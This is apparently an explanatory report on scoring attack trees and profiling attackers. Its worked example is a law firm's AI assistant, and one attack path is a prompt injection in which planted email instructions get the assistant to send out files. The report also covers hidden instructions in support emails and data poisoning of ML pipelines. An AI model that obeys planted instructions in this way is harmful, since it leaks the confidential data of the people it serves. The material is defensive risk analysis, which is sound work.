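Suppose the firm requires a lawyer to approve every email the assistant sends, and this cuts the chance of success for a3 from 50% to 10%. Path A's chance of success then falls from 14.25% to 2.85%. The lower figure is the path's residual success likelihood, the chance that the attack works against the defences in place if an attacker able to try it does so.

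The defence has cut path A's chance of success by four-fifths, but an attacker who can choose will now take path B, which still has a 12% chance. The best chance at the root therefore falls only from 14.25% to 12%. If an attacker tries all three paths, the chance of at least one success falls from 30.6% to 21.3%. A second improvement to a3 would barely change either figure, so the firm should look at its logins next.

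The defence also makes path C relevant again. Before it was added, path A was cheaper, needed less skill and was more likely to work, so A dominated C on all three measures. Now C has the better chance of success, 8% against 2.85%, so A no longer dominates it. An analyst who had deleted C from the tree would have missed this, so it is safer to keep dominated paths in the tree, hide them from the summary and recalculate the front after each change.

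An attack-defence tree includes defences in the diagram. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) allows each node to have one child from the opposing side. The firm can add email approval beneath a3, then add the attacker's way of getting past the lawyer beneath the approval. In Boolean terms, the step succeeds if the attacker carries it out and the defence does not hold.

Their cost rules treat a defence as something the attacker must overcome. In their example, an attack needs two steps, costing 5 and 7, and the attacker can defeat the defence for 6, so the total is 18. If the attacker cannot defeat the defence, its cost is infinite and the attack is ruled out. At the law firm, an approval step that nobody could get past would rule out path A and leave C as the cheapest attack at $1,000. If an attacker could get past it by spending $300 on making the message look routine,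 path A would still be the cheapest, at $810. According to *ADTool* (2013), which describes a program for scoring such trees, adding defences in this way requires no extra computing power.

A defence that sometimes fails fits better into the probability calculation. Lowering a3 from 50% to 10% has the same effect as adding a fourth leaf to branch A, "get the lawyer's approval", with a 20% chance of success.

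Defences cost money too. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, calculate how much difficulty a defender can create for the attacker at each level of spending. Suppose that email approval costs the firm $5,000, checking add-ons $2,000 and hardware keys for logins $3,000, and that each defence completely blocks its own path. The choices worth considering are these:

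| Firm's spending | Defences | Attacker's cheapest remaining path |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | A, $510 |
| $5,000 | Email approval | C, $1,000 |
| $7,000 | Email approval and add-on checks | B, $2,200 |
| $10,000 | All three | None |

The firm could also spend $5,000 on add-on checks and hardware keys, but path A would stay open and the cheapest attack would still cost $510. Other combinations have the same weakness. Copae and colleagues tested their algorithms on randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes and found that the algorithms could handle several hundred nodes. The tests measured computing time, so they don't show that the recommended spending would stop real attackers.

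### When one leaf serves several branches

The calculation from the leaves up can go wrong when a leaf has more than one parent. Suppose an outsider needs access to both the firm's mailbox and its file store. A stolen password opens the mailbox and costs $3,000. A bribed clerk can open the file store for $4,000. A stolen laptop that is still logged in opens both and costs $2,000. With P for the password, L for the laptop and K for the clerk, the tree is

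root = (P or L) and (L or K).

Stealing the laptop, which costs $2,000, is the cheapest way into both the mailbox and the file store. The AND rule counts that cost twice and gives $4,000, but the thief has to steal the laptop only once, so the true cost is $2,000. This error makes the system look safer than it is. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues demonstrate it using a tree of this shape with costs of 3, 2 and 4. Multiplying probabilities causes the same error. If the theft has a 20% chance of success and the other two steps have lower chances, multiplying gives 4% instead of the correct 20%.

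This happens because the calculation at each node uses only the values beneath it. At the AND node, there is no record of where the two figures of $2,000 came from.

Sometimes counting a repeated step twice is correct. Kordy and colleagues give the example of three doors that open with the same key. An attacker can treat them as one door when working out whether the attack is possible, but has to count all three when working out how long it will take. In their cost example, the total rises from 18 to 23 if a step costing 5 appears a second time. The analyst therefore has to decide whether two leaves with the same label are one action or two.

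The skill score doesn't have this problem, because the larger of 2 and 2 is still 2. Neither does the shortest time when steps run in parallel. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple calculation works for shared leaves if two conditions hold. Adding steps to an attack must never improve its score, and combining a value with itself must leave it unchanged, which is not the case for cost.

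For other scores, the analyst could list the attack paths, delete repeated leaves within each one and score what remains. This is correct but can be hopelessly slow. The alternative that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues propose uses a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. Every route through the chart takes the leaves in the same order and ends in success or failure. For the laptop example, the chart is short:

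1. Does the attacker steal the laptop? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the attacker steal the password? If no, the attack fails. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the attacker bribe the clerk? If no, the attack fails. If yes, it succeeds.

The algorithm works backward from the end of the chart. Success has a remaining cost of zero and failure an infinite one. At each question, "yes" costs the price of the step plus whatever remains on that route, "no" costs only whatever remains, and the algorithm keeps the cheaper answer:

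- question 3: min(∞, 4,000 + 0) = $4,000
- question 2: min(∞, 3,000 + 4,000) = $7,000
- question 1: min(7,000, 2,000 + 0) = $2,000.

Each leaf appears at most once on any route, so the algorithm never counts the cost of the laptop twice. The same chart can also show the second-cheapest attack, here the password and the clerk for $7,000. This is useful if the firm plans to encrypt its laptops and wants to know what the attacker would do next.

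The work grows in proportion to the size of the chart, which can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. The chart's size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is itself hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such tree. In practice, the charts are often compact. The analyst can also save time by separately solving any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its top node, then replacing that part with a single leaf.

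### Steps that must happen in order

The analyst can score cost and skill for a SAND node as for an AND node, because order affects neither. Order does affect time. Suppose two burglars want to enter the office with a copied key. Learning the alarm code takes two days, photographing the key takes one day and cutting the copy takes three. They can learn the code while they work on the key, but they cannot cut the copy before they have the photograph. The shortest time is therefore max(2, 1 + 3) = 4 days. A plain AND node would give max(2, 1, 3) = 3 days, which is too short.

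Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues add a rule for SAND nodes to those for OR and AND. The shortest attack time is the smallest of the children's times at an OR node, the largest at an AND node and their sum at a SAND node. In a tree with no shared leaves, the calculation still visits each node only once.

A tree is much harder to score when it has both ordered steps and shared leaves. If the same leaf sits under both children of a SAND node, an attacker who uses it would have to finish the step before starting it. Adding a step can therefore make a working attack fail, which never happens in a tree with only AND and OR nodes. An ordinary binary decision diagram doesn't help, because it records which steps the attacker takes but not when. Methods exist for particular scores, such as the shortest time, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left an efficient general method as an open problem.

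### Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5

Few firms know how much each step in an attack costs or how likely it is to succeed. A common shortcut is to rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply them, often using a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards encouraged many organisations to adopt these matrices, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

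However, such ratings are ordinal, which means they only show order. A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, compares treating it as twice as high to calling 70 degrees twice as hot as 35, and finds what appears to be the same mistake in safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

When the analyst multiplies ratings, the ranking of attacks can depend on which numbers label the levels. Suppose the firm rates a stolen login 4 for likelihood and 2 for harm, and a prompt injection 3 for both. The products are 8 and 9, so prompt injection ranks higher. Now suppose the firm holds the same opinion of both attacks but labels its five likelihood levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which keeps them in the same order. The stolen login's likelihood becomes 5, so the products are 10 and 9, and the stolen login ranks higher.

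Multiplying ratings along an attack path can also mislead. With the skill ratings above, paths B (2 × 2) and C (4 × 1) both score 4, although C needs a specialist and B does not. Splitting b1 into two steps, each with a skill rating of 2, would raise B's score to 8 without changing the attack. The rule in the earlier table avoids both problems because taking the largest or smallest rating uses only the order of the ratings. Ratings from 1 to 5 are therefore good enough for skill, but the cost and chance rules need real quantities.

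Ratings also lose detail. If a rating of 1 covers every chance up to 20%, all three paths at the law firm get a 1. Path A still gets a 1 after the firm introduces email approval, even though its chance has fallen by four-fifths. Cox calls this "range compression".

Broad bands can reverse a ranking. Suppose each likelihood band covers 20 percentage points and each harm band covers $100,000. An attack with a 19% chance of causing $190,000 of harm scores 1 × 2 = 2, while one with a 21% chance of causing $110,000 scores 2 × 2 = 4. But the average loss is $36,100 from the first attack and $23,100 from the second. According to Julian Talbot (2018), one of Cox's objections is that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards.

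Talbot, who writes on risk management, nevertheless defends matrices. He says they help a group set priorities consistently, and that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. On this view, the scores only rank risks, so a score of 8 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 4.

That argument supports rating attacks but does little to justify multiplying the ratings, since multiplying put the examples above in the wrong order. Julian Talbot accepts this point, and writes that multiplying likelihood by consequence "sets them up to fail". The firm can safely rank one attack above another if it rates the first at least as high on both scales and higher on one. When the scales disagree, as they do for the stolen login and the prompt injection, the firm has to judge how much extra harm would outweigh a lower likelihood, and multiplying hides that judgement in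 the labels.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ratings with measurable quantities and stating uncertainty as ranges or probability distributions. A range is often easier to defend than a single figure. The law firm might believe only that its assistant has a 10% to 60% chance of obeying a planted instruction. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the analyst can find the range at the root by calculating the tree once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. Without email approval, path A then has a 4.75% to 28.5% chance, against 12% for path B. The two paths are equally likely when the assistant obeys about 25% of the time, so the firm can find out which is more likely by testing whether its assistant obeys more or less often than that.

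## How attackers are matched to attacks by capability

The law firm now has a cost, a skill rating and a chance of success for each path. These figures describe the attacks, but the danger from each one also depends on who might attempt it. Path A costs $510 and needs a skill rating of 3, which is too much for some attackers and trivial for others. Suppose the firm is worried about three threat sources, again with invented figures:

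| Threat source | Money for the attack | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| An opportunist who sells stolen documents | $600 | 2 |
| A criminal group | $20,000 | 3 |
| A foreign intelligence service | No practical limit | 5 |

In 1998, Salter and colleagues based their method on comparing an adversary's resources, access and risk tolerance with what an attack requires. The system's owner then needs to consider countermeasures only for attacks that suit some adversary's resources and objectives.

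Schneier wrote that the attacker's characteristics determine which parts of the tree matter. For example, an owner worried about thieves can usually ignore attacks that would kill the attacker, but one worried about terrorists has to consider them.

### Pruning the tree

The analyst works out what each attack path requires in total and removes the path if any requirement exceeds what the attacker has, which Ingoldsby calls "pruning". In his example, a juvenile delinquent with $50 and little technical skill wants to burgle a house. Tunneling under the floor is too expensive and difficult for this attacker, so the analyst removes that path but would keep it for an attacker with more money and skill.

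Pruning the law-firm tree gives a different result for each threat source:

| Threat source | A. Prompt injection ($510, skill 3) | B. Stolen login ($2,200, skill 2) | C. Malicious add-on ($1,000, skill 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Too little skill | Too little money | Too little of both |
| Criminal group | Feasible | Feasible | Too little skill |
| Intelligence service | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |

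The lowest cost and the lowest skill at the root come from different paths, so the analyst has to compare each attacker with whole paths. The opportunist meets both minimums but cannot complete any path.

Looking at one leaf at a time can also mislead, because attackers use up money as they go. Someone with $2,100 could pay for b1 ($200) or b2 ($2,000) but not both. Skill, unlike money, isn't used up. The criminal group lacks the skill for c1, so the analyst can remove that leaf and the rest of branch C.

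Pruning can save the firm money. In the earlier spending example, blocking all three paths cost $10,000. If the firm needs to stop only the criminal group, email approval ($5,000) and hardware keys ($3,000) are enough, and it can skip the $2,000 add-on checks. It would need those checks if the group hired a specialist with a skill rating of 4.

Salter and colleagues treat access as a separate trait from money and skill. Suppose a lawyer who is about to leave the firm for a rival wants to take client files. The lawyer has $600 and a skill rating of 2, like the opportunist, but already has a password and the phone that receives the login codes. Leaves b1 and b2 therefore cost the lawyer nothing, which opens path B, a path the opportunist cannot use. To represent an insider, the analyst has to change the values on the leaves as well as the limits in the attacker's description.

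Ingoldsby treats some kinds of access as a yes-or-no requirement. For example, a leaf such as breaking down a door may require physical presence. An analyst can treat risk the same way, by marking the leaves that would expose the attacker's identity and removing them for any attacker who would not accept being identified.

### When the limits are wrong

Pruning fails if the analyst underestimates the attacker. Ingoldsby gives the example of the Enigma machine, which the German military used to encrypt messages in the Second World War. The Germans correctly believed that no group of people could try every setting by hand, but they did not foresee that the Allies would build machines to do it.

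Attacks can also become less demanding. According to Ingoldsby, a device for capturing network traffic cost about $50,000 in the 1990s, while free software now does the same job on any laptop. A path that the analyst removed because it was too expensive may therefore become feasible even if the attackers are no richer.

At the law firm, the opportunist can afford path A with $90 to spare but is one skill level short. If help from an AI system raised the opportunist's skill from 2 to 3, path A would become feasible. The firm should therefore record why it removed each path, writing "too little skill, by one level" rather than just "not feasible", so that it knows what to recheck when better tools appear.

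Ingoldsby writes that it is "not unusual" for pruning to remove 75% of the hypothetical attacks. He bases this on his own experience, not a study, and he sells software for this. The share also depends on how the analyst drew the tree, because including more far-fetched attacks raises the share removed without making the system safer.

### Replacing the cut-off with a curve

Ingoldsby calls pruning "quick and dirty". It checks each resource separately, although a real attacker would weigh them together. It also uses absolute cut-offs. An opportunist with a skill rating of 3 and $600 can carry out path A, but one with the same skill and $500 is ruled out for being $10 short, even though nobody can estimate the budget or the cost that precisely. Pruning also leaves out motive, although attackers will spend more on a goal that matters more to them.

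His remedy starts with a curve for each resource, showing how willing the attacker is to spend a given amount. The curve begins at 1, because anyone is willing to spend nothing, and falls to 0 at the largest amount the attacker could provide. The shape differs between attackers. A teenage hacker may be reluctant to part with $100 but happy to spend 25 hours on an attack, while a busy executive would rather spend the money.

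The analyst then multiplies the values from the curves. Ingoldsby compares two ways for the juvenile delinquent to burgle the house:

| Attack | Cost | Technical difficulty | Noticeability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break down the door | $25 → 0.90 | 10 out of 100 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Steal a garage-door opener, then break down the inner door | $30 → 0.79 | 10 out of 100 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.97 | 0.69 |

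Pruning would treat the two attacks as equally feasible, since both are within the $50 limit. With the curves, breaking down the door scores as slightly easier for this attacker. Like pruning, multiplication still rules out an attack that fails on a single resource, because one value of zero makes the product zero.

Ingoldsby knows of no research supporting the exact curves, but considers even a straight line more realistic than a sudden cut-off. Path A would use 85% of the opportunist's $600, so a straight line for money gives a willingness of 0.15. Even if AI help gave the opportunist enough skill for path A, the cost would still be a considerable deterrent. The criminal group's willingness would be 0.97 for path A and 0.89 for path B.

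One drawback of multiplying is that the result falls whenever the analyst adds another resource. An attacker with a value of 0.9 for each of five resources is well equipped for the attack but gets a product of only 0.59. Ingoldsby therefore suggests the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For the two burglaries, this gives 0.92 and 0.88. (He prints 0.577 for the second, which is an arithmetic slip.)

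The geometric mean makes a severe shortage look milder than the product does. With values of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.008 but the geometric mean is 0.20. An analyst who uses the geometric mean should still remove any path for which the attacker almost entirely lacks something essential.

To include motive, Ingoldsby adds curves for what the attacker hopes to gain. A juvenile delinquent may want $25,000 almost as much as $50,000, while an industrial spy may have no interest in less than $500,000. He combines the gains with a weighted sum, because an attack can be attractive without satisfying every wish. For a delinquent who weights money at 0.4 and destruction at 0.6, a burglary that scores 0.78 for money and 0.5 for destruction has a total of (0.4 × 0.78) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.612. The analyst then subtracts drawbacks such as the risk of prison.

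Multiplying feasibility by this benefit gives what Ingoldsby calls propensity. He hopes it approximates how often such an attacker, given the opportunity, would choose the attack, but admits this is difficult to prove because controlled experiments are hard to stage. His main support is that propensity approaches 0 when the attacker lacks the means or the motive, and 1 when the attacker has plenty of both. Many other formulas would also do this but give different values between those extremes, where most real attackers fall.

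### Keeping the attacker separate from the system

Lenin, Willemson and Sari (2014), in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, point out that leaf values such as the time a step takes depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the system. If a firm trains its staff while attackers acquire better tools, an analyst with a single figure for that step has no clear way to update it.

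They therefore keep two sets of values. Each leaf has a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time, which belong to the system. An attacker profile has a budget, a skill level and an amount of available time. An attack is feasible if it meets three conditions:

- The budget covers the total cost of all the steps.
- The skill level is sufficient for each step.
- The available time is sufficient for each step.

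The analyst can then apply several profiles to the same tree, or keep the profiles and change the tree. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues develop the same idea in *TRESPASS* as "plug-and-play attacker profiles".

The time condition checks each step separately because Lenin and colleagues assume that the attacker starts every step at once. This is too lenient when the steps must happen in order. In the office example, a burglar with three days would meet the condition for photographing the key and for cutting the copy, but the two steps together take four days.

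Lenin and colleagues also consider whether a feasible attack is worthwhile. From the attacks that fit the profile, their program looks for the one with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = chance of success × value of the goal − expenses.

Suppose the criminal group could sell the law firm's files for $10,000. Path A would bring an expected profit of 0.1425 × 10,000 − 510 = $915. Path B would bring 0.12 × 10,000 − 2,200 = −$1,000, so the group would choose A. If the files were worth $50,000, both paths would have an expected profit, $6,615 for A and $3,800 for B. The firm's exposure to profit-seeking criminals therefore depends partly on what its files would sell for. The formula is less useful for an intelligence service, which is not trying to make money.

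The loss on path B also depends on the attacker paying for everything in advance. A real group would probably spend $200 trying to get the password, and the other $2,000 only if that worked. Since b1 succeeds 30% of the time, the expected cost would be $200 + 0.3 × $2,000 = $800, and path B would bring an expected profit of $400. An analyst who dismissed path B as unprofitable would be wrong about such a group.

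Lenin and colleagues tested their program on randomly generated trees with up to 100 leaves. Checking a single profile added little computing time, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of profiles. The tests measured speed, and the researchers left real cases to future work. They also warn that the program's random search sometimes finds no attack that fits a profile. The search may have missed one, so an empty result does not prove that the system is safe from that attacker.

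The profile still has a sharp cut-off for skill. Lenin and colleagues suggest an alternative from the theory of examinations, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between skill and difficulty:

p = e^(skill − difficulty) / (1 + e^(skill − difficulty)).

When an attacker's skill equals the attack's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. For leaf a2, with a difficulty of 3, the opportunist would have a 27% chance, the criminal group 50% and the intelligence service 88%. These figures assume that each step between skill levels is one equal unit, which ratings from 1 to 5 do not justify. To use the formula seriously, the firm would need data on how often people of known skill succeed.

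Money can also affect the chance of success. In *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, Pieters and Davarynejad object that existing methods treat the two as independent, as if investing more in a step made an attacker no more likely to succeed. The law-firm tree has this fault because it gives a2 a cost of $500 and a 30% chance of success, when the criminal group could spend $5,000 testing different wordings on its own copy of the assistant to improve its chance. They propose a framework based on the strength of each control, in which the attacker's investment can change the chance of success.

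### NIST's threat sources

An analyst needs a list of attackers before comparing them with attacks. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, provides one that covers accidents as well. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt it for AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The table adds possible examples from the law firm:

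| Type | Kinds | Example at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Outsider, insider, privileged insider | The opportunist, or the departing lawyer |
| Group | Ad hoc, established | The criminal group |
| Organisation | Competitor, supplier, partner, customer | A rival firm, or the company that runs the model |
| Nation-state | State-sponsored attacker | The intelligence service |
| Accidental | User error, failure of an automated process | The assistant sends a file to the wrong address |

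The first four types are adversarial, and the analyst rates them by capability, intent and targeting. Intent is what the attacker wants to do, and targeting is how specifically the attacker is after this organisation. Rating the three separately keeps the analyst from assuming that the most capable attacker is the most dangerous. The intelligence service could use every path at the law firm, but it may have no interest in a firm that handles only house sales.

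Accidents involve no intent, so the analyst considers their range of effects and their likelihood. Accidents matter for an AI assistant because it can do serious harm while following an ordinary request. Pruning the attack tree by attackers' skill and money would miss this harm because there is no attacker.

### MATRA's two tables

MATRA first removes threat sources that lack a credible motive or a realistic way to reach the system. For each of the rest, the analyst rates every attack vector using two tables. Capability fit compares the attacker's technical capability with the skill that the vector requires:

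| Attacker's capability | Low skill requirement | Moderate skill requirement | High skill requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The analyst then combines capability fit with residual success likelihood to get the overall likelihood:

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
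|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For an accident, the analyst replaces capability fit with an estimate of how likely the event is to happen without an attacker.

Six of the nine cells in the capability-fit table are High, because an attacker with more skill than a step requires gains nothing from the surplus. The table therefore distinguishes between attackers mainly on difficult attacks. An amateur and an intelligence service get the same rating on an attack that requires little skill.

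Unlike pruning, the tables never rule out an attack. A low-capability attacker facing a step that requires high skill still has a Moderate likelihood if the system has no defence there. Keeping such attacks is safer if the firm has underestimated the attacker, but it leaves more attacks to consider. An attacker with a High fit has at least a Moderate likelihood, however good the defences are.

To apply the tables to the law-firm tree, suppose that skill ratings of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 as moderate, and 4 and 5 as high. Suppose also that the residual success likelihood is moderate for paths A and B and low for path C. Rating each path as a whole gives:

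| Threat source | A. Prompt injection | B. Stolen login | C. Malicious add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Moderate | High | Low |
| Criminal group | High | High | Low |
| Intelligence service | High | High | Moderate |

Path B is rated High for the opportunist, although it costs $2,200 and the opportunist has $600. In MATRA, Van hamme and colleagues consider motive and access when selecting threat sources, but they do not separately compare an attacker's money with the cost of an attack. The opportunist would be selected because they want the files and can email the assistant. The rating then depends on technical skill and the defences, and path B requires little skill.

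How much this gap in the method matters depends on the system. Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate MATRA on an attack that costs almost nothing, in which a customer hides instructions in a support email. If some attacks on a deployment are expensive, the analyst could first prune the paths the attacker cannot afford, then use the tables on the rest. Van hamme and colleagues allow for such changes, saying that other ways of assessing risk can be used within MATRA.

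Access raises a similar problem, because MATRA checks whether a threat source has some realistic route to the system and a given harm, not whether it has access to each vector. An attacker who can send email but cannot publish an add-on would pass because of the email. The analyst then has to remember to leave out path C or give it a rating that reflects the missing access.

MATRA rates the goal at the root by taking the highest likelihood where the attacker can choose between alternatives and the lowest where several things must all succeed. At the law firm, the most likely of the three paths is rated High for each of the three attackers. The root rating is therefore the same for all of them, even though pruning found zero feasible paths for one attacker, two for another and three for the third.

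In a full assessment, MATRA applies the tables to individual vectors before combining them, which can change the result. For the opportunist, leaf c1 has a Low fit but a high residual likelihood (80%), while leaf c2 has a High fit but a low residual likelihood (10%), so both are rated Moderate. Path C is then Moderate instead of Low, because neither leaf's rating reflects that the attacker has to overcome both obstacles. Van hamme and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which the method underestimates the risk when several moderate paths interact.

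### RAND's attacker levels

Analysts can also estimate directly whether a given kind of attacker could carry out a given attack. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues took this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND. It concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The researchers identified 38 attack vectors, defined five levels of attacker, and estimated how feasible each vector was for the different levels. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises the levels, which RAND calls operational capacities:

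1. Amateurs
2. Professionals who take opportunities as they arise
3. Organised cybercriminals and insiders
4. Institutions with leading cyber capabilities, on routine operations
5. The most capable of those institutions, on their highest priorities

The descriptions cover the number of people and their knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. Level 2, for example, represents one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. This is more specific than MATRA's "moderate capability" and includes money, which MATRA's tables omit.

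The levels describe operations rather than organisations. An intelligence service might be at level 4 for a routine target and level 5 for a top priority, because it would commit more people and money. The level therefore partly reflects motive. The law firm would do better to estimate how much effort the service would put into attacking it than to estimate the service's total resources.

The vectors fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, Hogan Lovells' summary of the report. One category is running unauthorised code, which includes exploiting flaws that already have a patch and zero-days, which the software's makers have not had a chance to fix. The first kind of attack needs a victim who has not updated the software, while the second usually needs an attacker who can find or buy an unknown flaw. Another category is compromising existing credentials, which would include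 path B at the law firm.

With 38 vectors and five levels, the analyst has 190 pairs to judge. Judging each pair directly lets the analyst consider money, time, skill and access together, so an easy but expensive attack need not receive the misleading rating that path B received for the opportunist. But each estimate combines the attacker's abilities with the strength of the system, which Lenin and colleagues were trying to avoid. If amateurs acquired better tools, the analyst would have to reconsider all 38 estimates for level 1.

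Nevo and colleagues also defined five security levels and gave preliminary examples of the protection each would require. A developer can decide which level of attacker it needs to withstand, then use the security levels to look up the measures likely to be necessary.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to algorithmic insights, such as discoveries about how to train a better model. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposes five security levels matched to the five levels of attacker. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The framework sets out what protection an insight would probably need against a chosen attacker, and the developer decides whether the insight is worth that protection.

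Insights are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, messages and people's memories. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such an attack may need little money or technical skill, but it needs access to the right person or room. A ranking based mainly on resources can therefore underestimate an attacker with that access.

### One ranking or several

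A single ranking from 1 to 5 works best when money, skill and time rise together, but often they do not. Zhang's example is a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and plenty of time. To rank this cell on a single scale, the analyst would have to decide which of these traits matters most before knowing what the attack requires.

Zhang's taxonomy, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, instead rates six attributes separately:

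| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts through an existing interface | Achieves things with AI that experts had not thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has no relevant knowledge | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
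| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Less than 24 hours | Six months or more |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. No analyst would assess them all, but writing down a tier for each attribute makes explicit the assumptions that a label such as "sophisticated attacker" leaves unstated.

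Zhang found many such labels in a survey of the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Magic's policy was unusually specific, describing an attacker with the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other policies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe attackers at all in the two areas Zhang examined, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

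Zhang's taxonomy covers people who misuse a model after its developer has released the weights, whereas the RAND levels from Nevo and colleagues cover people who try to steal the weights. The taxonomy describes only the attacker, so an analyst would have to rate the requirements of each attack on the same six scales before using it to prune a tree.

The taxonomy also leaves out some of what Salter and colleagues included. None of its six attributes covers risk tolerance, and access appears only as part of infrastructure, where a higher tier can represent an insider's privileges. Motive is also missing, because Zhang set out to classify capacities. The law firm could use the taxonomy to describe what an attacker can do, but would still need NIST's intent and targeting to judge whether the attacker would attempt the attack.

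The law-firm example would be better if it rated technical sophistication and domain knowledge separately. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, while domain knowledge is expertise in the kind of harm, such as breaking into computers. Leaf a2 requires someone who can write instructions that a language model will follow, while leaf b1 may only require someone who can deceive a lawyer with a fake login page. A criminal group with years of experience in fraud might be very good at b1 but very bad at a2, and a single skill rating of 3 cannot show that difference.

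Separate ratings would also make it easier to identify which abilities AI help improves. Zhang cites an experiment in which novices with access to several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. That is a gain in domain knowledge, and the same people may not have become better at manipulating an AI assistant. The opportunist would need help with that skill to be able to take path A.

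## Published assessments of machine-learning pipelines

The law firm's assistant contains a language model, but many machine-learning systems use a simpler model. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. A predictor estimates a quantity, such as a patient's blood sugar in an hour. An attacker cannot give these models instructions, but can feed them misleading inputs, corrupt the examples they learn from, or copy them. These attacks can start at any point in the pipeline, the series of steps that collects data, trains the model and delivers its answers.

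Researchers have assessed machine-learning pipelines with generic attack trees, an attack graph of a network, and a questionnaire that uses no tree. The trees and the graph date from 2021 to 2024, and the questionnaire dates from 2025.

### Trees for machine learning in general

Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, drew attack trees for a pipeline that belonged to no particular organisation. The researchers, who worked at the National Research Council of Canada, started from five security objectives:

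- protect the authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of the raw data
- protect the integrity and confidentiality of the features, the measurements that the model takes as input
- protect the integrity and confidentiality of the trained model
- prevent a biased model
- prevent misuse of the system

Xiong and colleagues then mapped the attack surface, meaning every point along the pipeline that an attacker might reach. They had already surveyed the literature for attacks on each stage, such as poisoning of the training data, evasion through the finished model's inputs, and theft of the model itself. The trees show how these attacks threaten the objectives. After building the trees, they chose defences for each stage without scoring the leaves, so their procedure does not rank the attacks.

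Xiong and colleagues describe attackers in some detail, but separately from the trees. An attacker may know everything about the system, only its design, or almost nothing. In increasing order of power, the attacker may be able to read the data, add to it, change it, or corrupt the logic behind it. They leave matching attackers to attacks until there is a concrete system to assess, which is reasonable because the same leaf can be easy in one system and impossible in another. For example, anyone with an account can add training examples to a spam filter that learns from the messages users report, but an outsider has no such opportunity when a hospital trains a predictor once on its own records.

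Xiong and colleagues call their results preliminary. They wanted later work to cover more kinds of machine learning and to add simple, direct attacks, such as tampering with an open-source model that others will download. The omission of simple attacks matters to anyone who reuses the trees, because an attacker may prefer a simple route to a sophisticated one.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (2024), by Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues at the University of Oulu in Finland, adds a risk analysis. The researchers consider violations of confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy in turn, because they thought the field lacked a thorough treatment of each and its risks. They evaluate the risk at each node of a tree to help determine the overall risk of an attack. They also describe the system's architecture and assets under several operating environments, which brings a generic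 tree closer to a real deployment.

The threats and attacks in these assessments come from a review of academic papers. Such papers are good evidence that an attack is possible, but researchers often choose attacks because they are new or technically interesting, so the number of papers on an attack is a poor guide to how often criminals attempt it.

### Scoring attacks on a model

Three years before Hoseini and colleagues, Bitton and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the Japanese company NEC tried to connect attacks on models with the network around them. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, they objected that existing risk tools described a computer only by its software, services and file permissions. Such a tool treats a change to a training file like a change to any other file, although the change may alter decisions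 that the model makes on another computer. Libraries for testing models measured how well an attack worked without accounting for where the model was running.

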